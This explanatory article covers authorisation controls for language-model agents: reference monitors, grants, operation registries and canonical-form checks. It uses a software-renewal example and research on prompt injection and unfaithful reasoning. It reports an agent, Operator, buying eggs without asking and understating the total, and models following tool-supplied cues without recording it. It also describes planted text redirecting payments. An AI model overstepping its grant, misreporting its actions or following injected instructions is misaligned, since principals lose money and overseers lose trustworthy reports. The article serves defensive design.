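# Authorising what language-model agents do: reference monitors, operation registries and the limits of stated purposes

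## Agents, tool calls and the idea of a reference monitor

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools on behalf of its principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses. It may search a company's records, send email, delete files or pay a supplier, choosing these actions itself as it works. Because these actions affect the principal, something has to decide which of them may take effect. Authorisation is the finding that a valid permission from the principal covers the exact effect at the time of the decision.

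Computer security researchers worked on this problem long before there were agents, when ordinary programs made the requests. Their central idea is the reference monitor, a component that checks every covered action before it takes effect and that the requesting program cannot bypass or alter. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey the mechanisms proposed for agents between 2024 and 2026. They find that the older principles still apply but need some reworking, because an agent makes decisions at run time that a programmer used to make in advance.

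### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose an office manager asks a procurement agent to renew the design team's software. The company has recorded a permission, called a grant, that allows the agent to renew 40 seats of the software with the present vendor, once, for at most 500 dollars. Each seat costs 12 dollars a month, so the monthly renewal costs 480 dollars. The remaining 20 dollars would pay for one more seat, but the grant does not permit a 41st seat because it also fixes the number of seats.

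The manager's request reaches the model as text. The program that runs the model, which developers often call the harness, adds descriptions of the available tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model may first look up the current contract and the vendor's price page, for example, and the results come back as more text. Then it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here the call specifies a payment tool, the vendor's account, 40 seats and 480 dollars.

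So far the model has only written text in an agreed format, which is all a language model does, and the company's money is untouched. The harness reads the call, finds the tool and runs it with the company's payment credentials. The vendor's service then charges the company and extends the licences. These changes are the call's effect, as distinct from the tool's name or description. A receipt goes back to the model as text, and the model tells the manager that it has renewed the seats.

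The company can stop the payment after the model proposes it and before the harness executes it. Before the proposal, the company has no definite action to judge, because the model may still be comparing suppliers and a plan in its notes may differ from the call it eventually makes. After execution, the money has gone, and recovering it takes a refund, which is a new action and depends on the vendor. In between, the company has a full description of the proposed action (tool, recipient, quantity, amount) and still controls the credentials. Checking before execution matters even more for an email, because the company cannot reverse the disclosure once the recipient has read it.

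An instruction in the model's prompt never to spend more than 500 dollars takes effect earlier, before the model proposes a tool call. It makes calls over that limit less likely, which is useful, but it does not block any that the model still produces.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects language-model applications to outside data sources and tools (Model Context Protocol, *Specification*, 2025). According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced it in 2024. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server that must remember something between calls issues a handle that comes back as an ordinary tool argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP also has an authorisation specification, but according to Zhou and Zhang, it standardises endpoint authentication and coarse-grained scopes. Another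 component has to decide whether a particular grant covers a 480-dollar renewal.

### The reference monitor and its three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. Existing defences put a barrier around the machine and its users, but the panel was concerned with a malicious user already inside the barrier, who has legitimate access and can write and run any program. To defend against such a user, whatever controls the running of programs must limit each program to the references that an external authority has permitted for the user on whose behalf it runs.

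An agent fits this description rather well. Its access is legitimate, the model's output determines its next step, and its permissions have to come from outside the agent. The design does not rely on the model's good behaviour, but using it does not require believing that the model is malicious.

Under the reference monitor concept, a mechanism checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised types of reference. Anderson represents the list as a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell holds the subject's privileges for that object, such as read, write or execute. The procurement agent's cell for the payment tool would also need to hold the vendor, quantity, ceiling and number of uses fixed by the grant.

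Anderson sets three requirements for any mechanism that implements the concept.

1. It must be tamper-proof. If the agent can edit the file that holds the 500-dollar limit, the limit protects nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. An agent that also controls a web browser with a saved company card has a second way to pay, and a check on the payment tool alone will miss it. The report draws a strict consequence: if some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
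3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

The third requirement, that people can analyse and test the monitor completely, is the easiest to neglect. Anderson supports it with a remark about "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. Such a team can find flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown. People can conclude more than that only if they can examine the mechanism exhaustively. This counts against using a second language model as the monitor, since nobody can at present analyse or test one completely, though it might still be useful as an extra source of warnings.

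A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, shows how a design can look compliant but fail. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But for input and output, the program had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. Anderson also cites several successful penetration exercises as evidence that it was not tamperproof. An agent's harness has a similar flaw if it checks the model's direct calls carefully but lets a helper program with broad credentials act unchecked.

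Anderson assumes that the system has identified every user correctly, that physical security and communications are sound, and that the hardware works. A monitor for agents depends on the same assumptions. If an impostor can pose as the office manager, the monitor will authorise the impostor's requests as though the manager had made them.

NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry, in the glossary of the US standards institute, defines the term as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. For the software renewal, it includes the monitor, the stored grants, the operation registry (a trusted list of permitted operations that the agent cannot edit), the component that holds the payment credentials, and the underlying operating system. The model should be outside it, so that a mistake by the model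 may waste time or produce a refused call, but cannot let through a payment that nobody permitted, as a mistake in the monitor can. Calling a component "trusted" here means that security depends on it, not that it has been shown to deserve that trust.

### Default refusal, complete checking, least privilege

Three years after the Air Force study, Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They said nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered the principles as warnings more than as absolute rules. Three of the eight matter most for agents.

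Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system forbids whatever nobody has expressly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who also chaired the Air Force panel. They argue that mistakes are easier to notice in a list of permissions than in a list of prohibitions. When a designer leaves out a permission, the system refuses something legitimate and a user soon complains, whereas a missing prohibition lets the system allow something it should not, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, a procurement agent with a blacklist of vendors can pay any vendor that nobody thought to list. The same reasoning favours a monitor that fails closed, meaning that it refuses when it lacks the information to decide.

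Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object. It is close to Anderson's second requirement, but Saltzer and Schroeder specify that "every" includes accesses during normal operation, start-up, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance. They are also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Suppose the monitor approved the renewal on Monday and the company withdrew the grant on Tuesday. If the monitor reuses Monday's result on Wednesday, it will authorise a payment that the company no longer permits.

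Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job needs. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege. The grant for 40 seats follows this principle. A company could instead give the agent its general purchasing card and trust it to buy only the software, and on most days the outcome would be the same.

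These permissions can change, and Saltzer and Schroeder give a test that accounts for this. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could gain access to file X, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the record of who has access, and whether he can change who may change that record. For the procurement agent, the equivalent question is whether any sequence of its tool calls could expand its permissions.

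### The confused deputy

A system can check every request and still do something that nobody with the right to permit it has permitted. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, had a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

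The operating system checked the request, and the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. Changing the compiler to avoid the billing file would have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. A new system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities helped until some applications turned out to need more than two. By then the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators.

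Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give, and the file's name alone would not authorise access.

An agent with company credentials is the same kind of deputy. Suppose an email, apparently from the vendor, gives new bank details, and the agent copies them into its payment call. The email's sender has then chosen who receives the company's money, using the agent's authority to pay. A monitor that checks only whether the agent may make payments will allow this one. It has to check whether the grant covers a payment to this account. A capability that can pay only the vendor's known account would prevent the mistake, although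 the model would still decide when to pay and, within the grant, how much.

### What is different about agents

In conventional software, the programmer specifies in the code which components call which, and untrusted data stays separate from the logic that controls the program. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent puts together its sequence of actions at run time, from text that mixes instructions with content it has found while working. This complicates least privilege, because the smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on the plan, which is often incomplete when the principal grants them. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, which it can process locally or send to a hosted service. Either method can produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party, which permission to process them locally does not cover. A finished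 report therefore does not prove that the agent stayed within its authority.

An agent's work can also continue after the conditions under which someone permitted it have changed. Zhou and Zhang mention a queued message that the principal no longer approves, and a failed acknowledgement that leaves it uncertain whether a delivery took place. If the vendor's receipt for the renewal gets lost and the agent tries again, the company may pay 960 dollars through two calls that each look correct, so the system needs a mechanism to enforce the word "once" in the grant.

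The other difference concerns the text that an agent reads. An agent must read to be useful, and what it reads should affect what it does. Zhou and Zhang separate this influence from authority. A trusted directory can provide evidence of which address belongs to an authorised recipient, but it cannot approve further disclosures. Similarly, the vendor's price page is good evidence that a seat costs 12 dollars. If it also states that customers must now take 60 seats, the agent should report this to the manager, because the grant still covers only 40. The agent's own reason for wanting to spend more does not extend the grant either, even when the reason is true.

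Language models receive the principal's request and the retrieved material as one body of text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by placing instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its principal.

A reference monitor limits what an injection can achieve, though it does not prevent the injection, because the planted text changes the model's proposal without changing the grant. An order for 60 seats, at 720 dollars, fails the check however the model came to propose it. But if planted text leads the agent to renew the 40 seats while the manager is still deciding whether to drop them, the call fits the grant and the monitor allows it.

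## Why a good reason to spend is not permission to spend

Suppose the procurement agent, while looking up the renewal price, finds that the vendor also sells an annual plan for the same 40 seats at 4,800 dollars. Twelve monthly renewals at 480 dollars each would cost 5,760 dollars, so the plan would save 960 dollars. The agent proposes to buy it and gives the saving as its reason.

The reason is true, the vendor and number of seats match the grant, and there would be only one payment. But that payment is 4,800 dollars, and the grant allows at most 500. The limit applies to the payment, not the monthly rate, so the agent could not justify the call by pointing out that the plan works out at 400 dollars a month. The full amount would leave the company's account at once. The monitor should refuse the call, and the agent should tell the manager about the offer.

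The argument for refusing has four steps.

1. The agent writes its own stated purpose. If a check accepts that purpose as grounds for a payment, the party being checked decides the outcome.
2. A purpose does not fix the payee, the amount, the number of payments or the date. Many different payments serve the same purpose.
3. Spending uses up something that belongs to someone else, and it is often hard to reverse.
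4. A model's stated reason may not be what drove its choice.

Steps 1 and 2 do most of the work. Step 4 is the most contested, and the conclusion would survive without it.

### Who writes the purpose, and what it leaves open

A monitor that allows any payment whose stated purpose is to save the company money can approve payments it should block, even when the agent is honest. The agent writes both the purpose and the amount, so the purpose adds no independent evidence. A model that has settled on a purchase can usually produce a plausible purpose for it, and an attacker who plants text in a web page can supply both the payment and its purpose.

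A more careful monitor could verify the reason instead of accepting it, which would be easy here because the prices are public and the arithmetic takes one line. The agent would then no longer decide the outcome alone, which answers step 1. But the monitor would have established only that the plan costs less than twelve renewals. A company can save money in many ways, and it has not agreed to pay for all of them. Zhou and Zhang draw a similar distinction when they describe Task Shield, which checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. They classify this check as a test of relevance, not an independent grant of authority.

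Checking only that a payment is relevant to the purpose allows too many payments. If the purpose is to keep the design team's software running, the agent could pay 480 dollars for a month or 4,800 for a year. It could buy 45 seats for 540 dollars in case the team grows, go through a reseller, or pay now for a renewal that is not due for three weeks. All of these serve the purpose, so a monitor that checks only the purpose cannot distinguish which of them the company has agreed to.

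A stated purpose could be much more specific, such as "to pay the present vendor 480 dollars, once, this month, for 40 seats", and leave almost nothing open. If the manager writes it into the company's records, it is effectively a grant, and a signed payment mandate could carry the same terms. If the agent writes it, the monitor has a precise description of the intended payment but still no evidence that the company agreed to it. Making the purpose more precise therefore fixes the defect in step 2 but not the one in step 1.

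### What the owner loses

Once the company has paid for the annual plan, it cannot spend the 4,800 dollars on anything else. The company may know of other needs for the money that the agent doesn't know about.

The claimed saving also depends on the company's plans. It assumes that the team will keep all 40 seats for a year, and the annual plan only becomes cheaper than monthly renewals after ten months. If the company drops the software after six months, the annual plan will have cost 1,920 dollars more than the 2,880 dollars it would have paid monthly. So the agent's price comparison is correct, but the company still might not save money. The manager may know how long the team will need the seats, which the vendor's price page can't show.

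Refusing also has a cost, but it is small here because the agent can make the permitted renewal and put the annual plan to the manager. If she takes the plan a month later at the same price, the delay will have cost the company 80 dollars, because it will have paid 480 dollars for a month that would have cost 400 under the plan. The loss could be larger if a discount ends tonight, or if a hosting provider will shut down a server unless someone pays within the hour. A company that expects such cases should provide for them in the grant, because an agent's claim of urgency is another stated purpose and does not authorise the payment.

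Step 3 depends on how much is at stake, so it carries little weight for a fully refundable ten-cent purchase. A company might reasonably give its agent a small allowance to spend at the agent's discretion, but that allowance would itself be a grant of permission.

### Whether the stated reason drove the choice

Many models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text records what shaped the answer. They used 15 open-weight models, meaning models whose developers have published the parameters.

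The study used 100 scenarios on which people's preferences differ, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Of its 5,100 samples, 100 had no cue about the user's preference and 5,000 did. The cue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The main analysis counted a response only if the same model had taken no firm position on that scenario without the cue. The same judge model read the reasoning and the answer in separate runs, so that it never saw both together.

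The main measure is the unverbalised adoption rate:

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

CFR is the share of cued answers that follow the user's preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer. UAR is the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without recording that decision. If half of the cued answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, UAR is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30%.

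Pooled across models, answers followed the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the cue arrived. On all 15 models, UAR was higher when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 0.03 to 0.21. This is unfavourable for a procurement agent, which gets prices, offers and vendors' claims through tools. When Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute each piece of information to its source, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unrecorded adoption rose for cues in the user's message.

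The study concerns opinions rather than purchases, and it measures what is written in the reasoning without establishing what caused the answer. A second judge model reproduced the pattern but identified recorded decisions more often for every model tested, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

Two studies of shopping show that influences an agent might not mention can make it spend noticeably more. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two matched products and added a seller's sentence to one of them, such as a claim to be the best-selling model. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. They tested six kinds of cue. With each kind, the models chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price premium needed to offset the cue ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.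 The largest premium would add about 21 dollars to the price of 100-dollar headphones. The models answered with a single word, so the experiment did not test what reasons they would have given, and the models it used, such as GPT-4o, are well behind current ones.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models shop on a simulated website and compared them with 30 people. Nudges such as a "best seller" badge raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. On the same product pairs, the effect was 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 13.4 for GPT-5 and close to zero for some other models. An agent that picked a product because of such a badge could still truthfully say that the product has good reviews.

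Some evidence, however, suggests that a model's stated reason can influence its choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates and name what a rejected one lacked, then inserted a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one run with three models, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). The same comparison found no reliable effect with three other models, or with six candidates instead of four. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile given to the model contained the fact it said was missing.

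*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help other models predict what it will do. About 7% of explanations from frontier models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% for two small models. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that open-weight models differed by as much as 50 percentage points in how often their reasoning acknowledged a hint.

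Stated reasons seem to be informative on average but unreliable in any single case, to a degree that depends on the model. A monitor has to decide single cases, so step 4 holds for now, though it could fail as models improve. Even if it did, the company would know for certain only that the agent proposed the annual plan to save 960 dollars, and the payment would still be outside the grant.

### The objection from implied authority

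The law lets people who act for others spend money on some things that nobody itemised. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of US law on such people. Its section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, gives an agent actual authority to do what the principal's statements and conduct designate or imply. The authority also covers "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. The casebook's example is a driver asked to take a package across the country. The driver may buy petrol at the principal's expense, because the delivery needs it, but may not buy a gaming system.

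So a stated objective can imply permission to spend, and this is the strongest objection to the argument. If an employer does not have to list the petrol as a permitted expense, it seems excessive to make a company list every payment its software agent may make.

The objection is partly right. A principal's purpose does carry some authority, and a monitor that ignores it will refuse payments that the company wants. Suppose the vendor has to add 8% sales tax to the renewal, which brings the total to 518.40 dollars, 18.40 over the ceiling. The monitor refuses the payment, but many employees would make it without asking, and many managers would be annoyed to be asked.

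In law, however, an agent cannot create its own authority by stating a purpose. Under section 3.01 of the Restatement, actual authority comes from something the principal has conveyed to the agent, and the objectives in section 2.02 are the principal's. The driver may buy petrol because the principal asked for the delivery, but may not buy a new van just by explaining how the principal would benefit. In the software example, the manager's objective was to renew the design team's seats. The agent added the objective of cutting the year's costs, so that objective gives it no authority, just as the benefit of a new van gives the driver none.

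The doctrine itself also does not authorise the annual plan. The plan is not necessary for the renewal, because the monthly payment achieves it. A principal can also limit the authority that a purpose implies, and a recorded ceiling of 500 dollars does so clearly. A commentary on international commercial law at Trans-Lex extends authority to all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purposes, unless there are clear indications of a more limited authority.

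The comparison with law is limited. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, so the doctrine applies to software by analogy. In practice, timing is a more important difference. A court decides whether an agent's reading was reasonable after the event, when it can hear both sides and hold a person responsible, whereas a monitor has to decide before the payment, usually within moments, and the model has no assets to cover a mistake. Even when an agent lacks authority, the principal may be bound under section 2.03 if the other party reasonably believed that the agent had authority and that belief is traceable to the principal. If a court extended this rule to software, a vendor that took an order through the company's own account might be able to keep the 4,800 dollars.

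Separating the principal's purposes from the agent's settles the case of the annual plan, but harder cases remain. Suppose the manager had written, "Renew the software and keep this year's costs down", and the company had set no ceiling. The saving would then serve the principal's own purpose, and a human buyer might reasonably sign up for the year. Someone has to translate the manager's sentence into permitted payments. If the model does it, the payments again depend on the agent's judgement, because an agent that may interpret its instructions freely has much of the power of one that writes them. Section 2.02 permits this risk with human agents but limits it to what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood. There is no agreed equivalent for a language model.

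Other hard cases involve an act that the principal clearly permitted but that has an extra effect. In one example from the casebook, a photographer authorises her business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and a magazine's cheque states on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. The casebook does not give an answer, but the release seems to fall outside the manager's authority, which the manager understood to cover only endorsing and depositing. The software equivalent would be a 480-dollar renewal whose new terms commit the company to three more years. The vendor, seats, amount and number of payments all match the grant, but the company has taken on an obligation that nobody there agreed to.

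### The agent that bought the eggs

A real purchase in February 2025 raised the same question about how far an objective extends. *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes columnist Geoffrey Fowler's test of Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser. Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. To let it search, he logged it in to grocery delivery services where he had saved his credit cards.

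Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to another service, Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a $7.99 delivery fee, a $3 priority fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. It never asked for permission, and when it reported the purchase afterwards, it gave the total as $19.68.

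The purpose in this case came from the principal, and the purchase was relevant to it but went beyond what he had asked. Finding the cheapest eggs may well require filling a basket, because shops often show their fees only at that stage, as Fowler had said of the first shop. But it does not require paying. On the reasoning of section 2.02, filling the basket is like the petrol, and paying is closer to the gaming system.

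OpenAI said in its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It also promised better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask. This suggests that the model at least partly decided when to ask. If so, the component that proposed the purchase also helped to decide whether the purchase needed consent, which is the weakness that step 1 describes. A separate monitor enforcing a grant that covered searching and filling baskets, but not paying, would have stopped the order without needing to check whether the eggs were cheap.

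This is one incident with an early preview product, and Fowler could reconstruct only part of what happened. It shows that the failure can occur but not how often. Saved cards made the failure possible, because logging in for a search also let Operator pay.

### AIRGuard: information and authority

In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) build a working guard that distinguishes a reason for an action from permission to take it. They call it "authority confusion" when an agent treats content that an attacker can influence as sufficient justification for an action. For example, an instruction may sound like a routine audit requirement but have nothing to do with the task. Like Zhou and Zhang, they separate influence from authority, and they specify that the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an effect.

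AIRGuard sits between the agent and its tools. It first converts each tool call into a standard description with four parts:

- the capability the call uses, such as sending or paying
- the target
- the expected effect
- the resource that most directly led the agent to propose the call

It uses the expected effect, not the agent's account of its intentions. For the annual plan, the effect would be a $4,800 charge, and the influencing resource would be the vendor's price page.

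AIRGuard keeps authority in a separate record that lists who issued it, who received it, which targets and capabilities it covers, when it expires, and the default response for anything it does not cover. The record is invalid if the issuer is a web page or a tool result. A single step may have narrower authority than the whole task, but never wider.

For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk, partly by considering whether the effect is necessary for the task. This estimate can only make the response stricter, so a low-risk rating cannot permit an action outside the grant. AIRGuard can therefore safely consider the agent's reasons, because a bad reason can prompt closer scrutiny but even a good one cannot authorise spending. The possible responses range from allowing the call, through asking the user and running it in isolation, to blocking it. For the annual plan, asking the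 manager would be the sensible choice, and the question should mention the 960-dollar saving.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, a benchmark with 91 attacks and 50 harmless tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 36.3% without a defence to 5.5% with AIRGuard. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 20.9% to 3.3%. On a second benchmark, DTAP-150, the Haiku agent completed 76% of the harmless tasks under AIRGuard, compared with 52% and 42% under two other defences. Putting the same policy in the model's prompt, without enforcing it in code, helped only modestly.

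These are good results for a defence against attackers, but they are less informative about the annual plan, where there is no attacker and the agent has a better idea that its instructions don't allow. AIRGuard also shares the difficulty with implied authority. It treats the user's task as a source of authority, so something has to judge which effects the task justifies, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong when the task is broadly worded.

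### Justification as a record that machines can check

The word "justification" has a rival use that could easily mislead a reader here. In He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, a Justification Proof is a structured record of the basis on which a system may authorise an action. He and Yu state expressly that it is neither an explanation in natural language nor a transcript of the agent's reasoning. It has five fields:

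- the exact change that the agent proposes
- the relevant facts at the time of the decision
- the policies that apply, with their versions
- an assessment of the risk and of how strong an approval the change needs
- the maximum authority that the system may issue, with limits on action, resource and time, and any further obligations

Their example is an agent trying to shut down a server. The agent's remark that the server appears unused would be a reason in the ordinary sense. The proof instead names the server, records its traffic, its owner and the systems that depend on it, and identifies the rules on destructive actions. Its last field either permits nothing or permits only shutting down that server within a set period, perhaps after another check of the traffic.

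The agent only proposes the change, and the surrounding infrastructure constructs the proof. He and Yu treat the proof as only a claim until several independent evaluators have examined it. These may include a policy checker, a simulation and a person. If they approve, the system issues a temporary credential whose scope cannot exceed the limit in the proof. An auditor can later repeat the decision from the stored record without reconstructing the model's reasoning.

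For the annual plan, the proof would show a payment of 4,800 dollars, a grant capped at 500, and a final field that permits no payment unless someone with the power to extend the grant does so. The saving might appear among the facts for a human evaluator to consider, but it would not raise the limit.

In He and Yu's design, the trusted computing base includes the proof builder, the evaluators, the credential issuer and the evidence store, as well as the underlying system that intercepts the agent's actions. They assume that none of it is compromised. That is a lot to trust by Anderson's standard of complete analysis. A correct record also cannot repair a bad policy. If the company had mistakenly entered a ceiling of 5,000 dollars, the proof for the annual plan would still be valid.

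## The registry of permitted operations

A grant and a tool call describe the same purchase in different terms. The grant for the software renewal covers 40 seats from the current vendor for at most 500 dollars, while the call contains a tool's name and arguments such as a supplier number and the figure 480. To compare them, the monitor needs a description of what the tool does with those arguments. The operation registry stores this description in a record for each operation.

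A registry record describes what an operation does, but gives nobody permission to use it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, also separates description from permission. Its tool records contain a name and version, the valid inputs, the kind of side effect, rate limits, checks to run before and after the call, and audit requirements. A separate capability, much like a grant, specifies which tools an agent may call, on which resources, with what range of arguments, during what period, and whether a person must approve the call.

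### A record for the renewal

The company's record for its payment operation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | pay_vendor, version 3 |
| Required arguments | payee (a supplier number), amount (US dollars, above zero), seats (a whole number), billing month |
| Optional argument | memo (short free text) |
| Effects | Charges the company no more than the amount, in favour of the payee; renews that number of seats for the billing month; sends the memo to the payee |
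| Resources | The company's software budget; its licence contract with the payee |
| Can it be undone? | Only by a refund, which needs the payee's agreement |
| Who vouches for the record | The finance systems team, which tested version 3 |

Suppose the agent calls pay_vendor with payee 2071, 480 dollars, 40 seats, October and the memo "Routine maintenance, no new spending". The monitor determines the effect in four steps.

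1. It looks up pay_vendor in the registry and refuses the call if there is no record. Operation names have to be unique for this to work, as *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, requires.
2. It checks the arguments against the record. It refuses the call if the amount is missing or negative, or if there is an argument that the record does not list.
3. It finds supplier 2071 in the company's own supplier file and takes the bank details from there. New bank details in an email therefore cannot enter the payment.
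4. It fills in the effects: the call pays vendor 2071 at most 480 dollars, renews 40 seats for October, and discloses the memo to the vendor.

The monitor then compares this effect with the grant. The memo's claim about spending does not affect the calculation, so if the agent entered 4,800 dollars for the annual plan and kept the same memo, the effect would be a payment of 4,800 dollars. The memo still needs its own entry, because an agent could put confidential information in it and the vendor would read it.

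The record above says "no more than the amount", which is accurate only if the tool passes the approved amount to the payment service as a ceiling and the service declines any higher charge. Many purchasing tools take only a product and a quantity and leave the seller to calculate the price, so the monitor cannot derive the amount from the arguments. Without a ceiling, it might approve a renewal estimated at 480 dollars, and the company would pay 518.40 after tax.

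### Certified procedures

A similar idea appeared in commercial computing in the 1980s. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had served the military's need for confidentiality at the expense of integrity, which businesses needed more. They proposed a policy based on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

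Keeping a company's ledger secret does not stop a clerk who can open it from altering a balance, so integrity needs its own protection. In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change protected data only through certified procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. A procedure for posting a payment to a supplier, for example, might reduce the bank balance and the debt together, so that the clerk cannot change one without the other. The system also keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and runs a procedure only for a combination on the list.

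Two of the model's rules apply to agents almost unchanged. The first is that a procedure must either turn unverified input into valid data or reject it, whatever the input contains. The arguments that a language model writes count as unverified input. The second is that only the person who certifies a procedure may change the list of who can use it, and that this person may not run the procedure. An agent that could write a new tool, register it and then call it would break this rule.

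Certification is harder for agents' tools, however. A company can inspect a procedure that runs on its own computers and control when it changes, but many tools run on another company's servers, and that company can change them without notice. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* compares tools to the system calls of an ordinary operating system, but notes that tools may appear, change or disappear while the agent is running.

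### One operation for many wordings

An agent can ask for the same effect in many ways, and the monitor should reach the same decision each time. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a system that first converts every proposal into a canonical form, meaning a single standard description for all proposals with the same effect. His example has three versions:

- the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production"
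- a call to a tool named "deploy", with the environment given as "prod"
- a call with the action "release" and the environment "production"

All three become the operation "deploy" on the resource "payments", in the production environment. The full form has seven fields: the actor on whose behalf the action runs, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the "blast radius" (how much the action could affect) and the context.

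The conversion to canonical form first extracts the details that matter for execution and discards the agent's written justification, its reasoning and the prompt. It then fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary, puts the fields in a fixed order and computes a hash, a short code that identifies the result. The policy check receives only the canonical form and its hash, so a persuasive justification cannot affect it.

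The hash also lets the system recognise repeated requests. If the vendor's receipt goes missing and the agent proposes the October renewal again, the second proposal has the same hash as the first. In Fatmi's test, 64 parallel processes submitted a million copies of one action, and the action never ran twice. But the form must contain enough detail to tell a duplicate from a new purchase. Without the billing month, November's renewal would have the same hash as October's, and the system might block a payment that the company wants.

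The conversion may leave one thing under two names, so that an agent pays the same vendor through two supplier numbers and neither payment reaches the vendor's limit. It may also treat different things as the same, such as 480 dollars and 480 euros, so that the monitor approves the wrong payment. The second mistake is probably more dangerous because it can turn a valid permission into permission for something else.

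Tests of consistency do not rule out either mistake. Fatmi reports that, on one developer's workstation, 10,000 trials produced a single hash and the whole decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. This shows that the program applies its equivalence rules consistently and quickly, but someone still has to write the right rules. The plain-English sentence in his example is the hardest case, because a converter must interpret it before the rules can apply. Fatmi includes this converter in the trusted computing base. If the converter were a language model, the company's money would again depend on a model's judgement, so it is safer to accept only structured calls for payments.

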